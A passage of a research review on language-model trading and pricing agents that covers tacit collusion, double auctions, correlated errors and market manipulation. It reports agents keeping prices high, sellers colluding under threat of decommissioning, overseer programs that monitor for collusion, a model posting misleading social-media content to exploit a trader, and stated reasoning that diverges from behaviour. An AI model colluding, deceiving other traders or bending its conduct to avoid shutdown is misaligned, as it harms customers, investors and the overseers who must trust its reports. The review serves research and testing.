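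Competing firms may buy agents from different suppliers. Lee tested this case in October 2026 with four firms in a similar market, using the cheapest models from four providers with their reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the joint-profit price was 2.05. The table shows the results for the last 50 periods.

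| Models running the four firms | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model had nearly competitive profits, but the evidence that mixing caused this is weak after Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures (*p* = 0.12).

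High prices did not always mean successful collusion either. The GPT agents drifted above the price that would maximize their joint profit and lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have under competition. Every Gemini agent opened at a price of 3.00. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, all four firms stayed at that price and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

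Agents also did not reliably punish undercutting. After period 30, Gemini agents responded to a rival's new undercut by cutting their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. An agent might still keep its price high because it expects a price war if it undercuts, even if its rival would not start one. A deviation test that records only the rival's response would not detect that expectation.

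Lee also found that the models holding the highest prices earned less than rivals that priced a few cents lower. Such price differences can last when customers see the products as different. Under the study's demand formula, a firm that charges 0.05 more than a rival sells only about 18% less. A dealer that asks 0.05 more than a rival for the same share may sell nothing, so high-priced agents would have more reason to cut their quotes in a dealer market.

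### A written ban and an enforced one

A firm could tell its agent not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested that approach in a market where two firms choose how much of several products to make. The firms can collude by dividing the products between them, which leaves each with less competition. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using some pairs of agents from the same provider and others from different providers.

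Without any rule against collusion, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. When a separate program monitored the market, applied published sanctions and kept a permanent log, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs (five out of 90).

This result weakens the case for relying on instructions alone, although it doesn't test Jonathan Hall's suggestion of training models on the rule book. Enforcement would also be harder in market making, because a wide spread can have causes other than collusion, while a firm that stops making a product leaves an obvious sign of market division.

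### Agents in double auctions

A stock exchange's order book is a form of double auction, in which both buyers and sellers post offers. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a double auction with five buyers and five sellers, mostly running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, and buyers valued it at $100. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, so at most 150 trades were possible.

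The researchers varied whether sellers could send each other messages. In some sessions, an overseer checked the messages for collusion and could restrict them. In others, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission agents that did not keep profit margins healthy. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing total profit by the average profit per lot.

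| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 80 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 45 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 60 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 25 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 30 |

The overseer lowered prices only when sellers were not under pressure to make more profit. Pressure raised the price by almost $6 but did not clearly raise profit, because sellers made fewer trades. They earned less than a well-run cartel would have. The apparent effect of messages on prices is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap and each condition had only ten sessions.

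In Agrawal and colleagues' market of five buyers and five sellers, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100. They treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. A price of $96 therefore shows that sellers got a larger share of the gains, but it doesn't show that they charged more than competition allows. The sellers did try to coordinate in their messages, but agreeing on prices by message is explicit collusion, not tacit.

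Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, used a clearer benchmark. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had different private values, and supply met demand at $2.00 with six trades per round. The agents could not message each other. For each of three models, the researchers ran ten simulations of five rounds and compared the results with a classic 1962 experiment on people.

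None of the models fully converged on the competitive outcome. By the last round, trade prices typically differed from $2.00 by 3.5% in markets of people and by 12% to 28% in markets of agents. In the GPT-5.4 markets, agents made only two to four trades per round and achieved 36% to 67% of the possible gains from trade.

This experiment comes closest to measuring a spread, because it records how large a gap agents would accept between the best bid and the best ask to trade. Agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a gap of about $0.50 on average. Those on GPT-5.4 mostly improved their offers by a cent at a time and waited until the gap had almost closed before trading. Many worthwhile trades can therefore fail to happen in a market even if the spread is narrow when agents do trade.

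Making agents more sophisticated may not help them trade. Aldridge recounts a 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which programs that made random offers, limited only by a rule against trading at a loss, did almost as well as people. Random traders sometimes make generous offers by chance, while agents that all hold out for one more cent can run out of time to trade.

Struski and colleagues also question how researchers recognise collusion. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that sellers may use one-cent price cuts to signal that they want to cooperate, but agents in the 2026 experiment made the same tiny changes while trying to outbid each other. A high price alone is weak evidence of collusion if agents miss the competitive price even without colluding.

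None of these experiments has language-model market makers competing on both a bid and an ask. Fish and colleagues study product prices, as does Lee, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues study output. Each agent in the two double auctions only buys or only sells. The experiments show that language models can sustain high prices without Q-learning's long training, but they don't show that the models would widen a dealer's spread.

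### When agents make the same mistakes

Agents can also cause harm together without coordinating. If thousands of them run on one model and misread the same news, they may all sell at once. Unlike collusion, this can cost the agents' owners money. But shared mistakes can sometimes raise profits, as they did for Dou and colleagues' speculators, which all learned to avoid profitable large orders.

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group, but shared ones do not. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a standard formula. They take the part of each agent's order that the gap between price and true value does not explain. If that part has variance σ² for each of *N* agents and an average correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the group's average is

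(1 − ρ) × σ² / *N* + ρ × σ².

Adding agents reduces only the part of the variance that is independent across agents. In an experiment with seven language models and 64 trading scenarios, the variance for a single model was 0.021. If 100 agents were independent, the variance of their average would be about 0.0002. With the correlation that Ross and colleagues measured, it stays at about 0.010 no matter how many agents are added. More capable models were also more alike, but this finding rests on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models.

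Agreement among agents can make prices more accurate. When Ross and colleagues replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language-model agents, prices moved closer to the asset's true value. But when every agent read the same comments claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, and only language-model agents traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Part of this increase came from agents following instructions, because the comments also told them to trade on the lower value. The market maker in this simulation always charged a spread of 0.5%, so the experiment can't show how spreads would respond.

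The mathematical analysis in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about extreme losses. When all the agents share a model, adding more agents cannot reduce expected losses in the worst cases below a certain floor.

### A model of AI-managed wealth

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates how much independence remains when AI agents manage many people's savings. Kohli assumes that 60% of the variation in an agent's views comes from its model and 40% from the client's circumstances, and that 48% of the model's part is common to all providers. In September 2026, one provider had about 80% of worldwide chatbot use, which gives two random users a 66% chance of sharing a provider. The average correlation between two agents' views is then

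0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49.

However many clients there are, their average view varies as much as the average view of about two independent investors (1 / 0.49). Spreading clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise the equivalent number of investors only to 3.5, because the providers' models also resemble each other.

In Kohli's simulation of 20 shares, the agents' shared views mostly move money from one share to another. The selling behind market-wide crashes comes mainly from automatic safety rules. Some agents sell when volatility rises, and others halve a client's holdings after a loss of 15%. These sales push prices down, which can trigger more sales.

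In the worst 1% of five-day periods, agents managing 5% of the market push it down by at least 1.41%, and agents managing 15% push it down by at least 2.16%. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, they added 8.58 percentage points to a fall of 39.7%. The agents made the slower decline of 2008 slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought back before the low point.

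Using more providers did not reduce this selling. Varying the safety rules between clients, spreading sales over several days and limiting agents' share of trading together reduced it by 63%. More providers did help when only one provider's model went wrong. A false signal to a provider with 80% of the agents lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it was one of ten equal-sized providers.

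These figures come from formulas that imitate AI advice, not from language models that trade, and they depend on uncertain assumptions about adoption and safety rules. The figures are more useful for comparing remedies than for forecasting the size of a future crash.

The model has no competing market makers, but its results suggest how shared errors could widen spreads without collusion. Suppose 1,000 clients each buy or sell one share. The imbalance between purchases and sales has a standard deviation of about 32 shares if they choose independently, but about 700 if their choices have a correlation of 0.49. Market makers have to absorb that imbalance and would need a wider spread to cover the extra inventory risk.

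Adding market makers could also increase competition less if they share a model. Suppose each of ten dealers has a 10% chance of realising that a lower ask would be profitable. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one undercuts the others is about 65%. If they all rely on the same judgement, the chance stays at 10%.

### Speculators that exploit trend followers

Informed AI speculators could also coordinate to profit by manipulating positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research by Itay Goldstein and Winston Dou on this possibility.

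In a hypothetical example of this kind of manipulation, two speculators know that an asset is worth 100. They buy it at an average of 101, which pushes the price to 102. Trend followers buy because the price is rising, which pushes it to 106. The speculators then sell to them at an average of 104 and earn 3 per unit, and the trend followers lose money when the price returns to 100. Each speculator would gain by selling before the other, so the manipulation works only if both wait for the trend followers to buy.

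These profits come from moving the price, not from charging a wide spread. But market makers might widen their spreads to protect themselves against speculators that can predict when the price will reverse.

A single agent may also be able to manipulate others. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, describes a simulation in which a learning program controlled a language model that posted on social media. The program learned to mislead a trader that followed public sentiment, and its own profit rose by about 50%.

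In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, written for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents can learn how people respond, while people may be unable to predict the agents. He calls for segmented markets that preserve a human fallback. Segmentation could protect some investors from manipulation, but it might also leave fewer market makers competing in each segment, which would tend to widen spreads.

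### How far deployment has gone

Agents already trade real money, but the evidence of their use is much stronger for investing than for market making. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% had used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% had used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. These figures overstate autonomous trading, because asking a chatbot about a share is very different from letting an agent trade it. Broadly autonomous agents were also rare in the Bank of England and FCA survey.

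The agents' results so far give firms reason for caution. In Alpha Arena, a public contest that Ren and colleagues describe, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, and most lost money over a short season. In another test, only one of nine models made a profit over 24 trading days, although US shares fell 6.9% in that time. Tests on past data can look much better because a model may already have read what happened next. In one study, agents' returns relative to risk fell by 51–62% once the test moved past the end of their training data.

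Language models are slow, which limits their use as market makers. Lee's agents wrote 73 to 112 tokens, or pieces of words, for each price, whereas Aldridge describes races between high-frequency traders that last microseconds. A language model is therefore more likely to answer requests for quote or adjust the settings of a faster program than to update every quote on an order book. It could still influence the spread in either role.

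Ren and colleagues found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations or from agents within one firm, so it is unclear whether deployed agents collude.

### What to test before adding agents

Like Q-learning programs, these agents need to be tested together, in a simulated market with noisy profits and a known competitive spread. An exchange or regulator is better placed to run this test than the firms themselves, because firms that share their agents' instructions or quotes to arrange it could create another competition problem.

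The test needs many runs because agents' behaviour varies widely. In Lee's market with one of each model, the profit index had a standard deviation of about 0.65 across runs. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between two mixtures at two standard errors would take about 85 runs of each mixture, more than four times as many as Lee used.

Testers should run each agent against copies of itself, the models that rivals are likely to use, and a mixture of both. They should test mixtures rather than only count suppliers, because two Gemini and two Claude agents earned more together than either model did alone. They should also give every agent the same false news and measure how far their orders move in the same direction. If the agents use automatic selling rules, testers should vary those too, because they mattered more than the choice of provider in Kohli's simulation.

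An AI agent's instructions need the same scrutiny as its code. A tester could compare the firm's usual wording with versions that stress profit, market share or a threat from management, and measure the spread under each. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which software that automatically improved prompts found instructions that kept prices near the monopoly level, even in new markets. A firm that picks the most profitable wording in a simulation could unknowingly choose one that leads to collusion.

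A deviation test should measure agents' expectations as well as their reactions. After the forced undercut, the tester can replace an agent's notes with a statement that rivals will not retaliate. If the agent then narrows its spread, the expectation of a price war was helping to keep the spread wide, whether or not a price war would have followed.

The agents' own explanations are a poor substitute for these measurements. In one study that Ren and colleagues review, the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour still charged more than the competitive price. In another study, the largest models made the same decision on identical inputs only 50–96% of the time, so one test that finds no problem proves little. Suppliers can change a hosted model after a firm has approved it, and each change is a reason to repeat the test.
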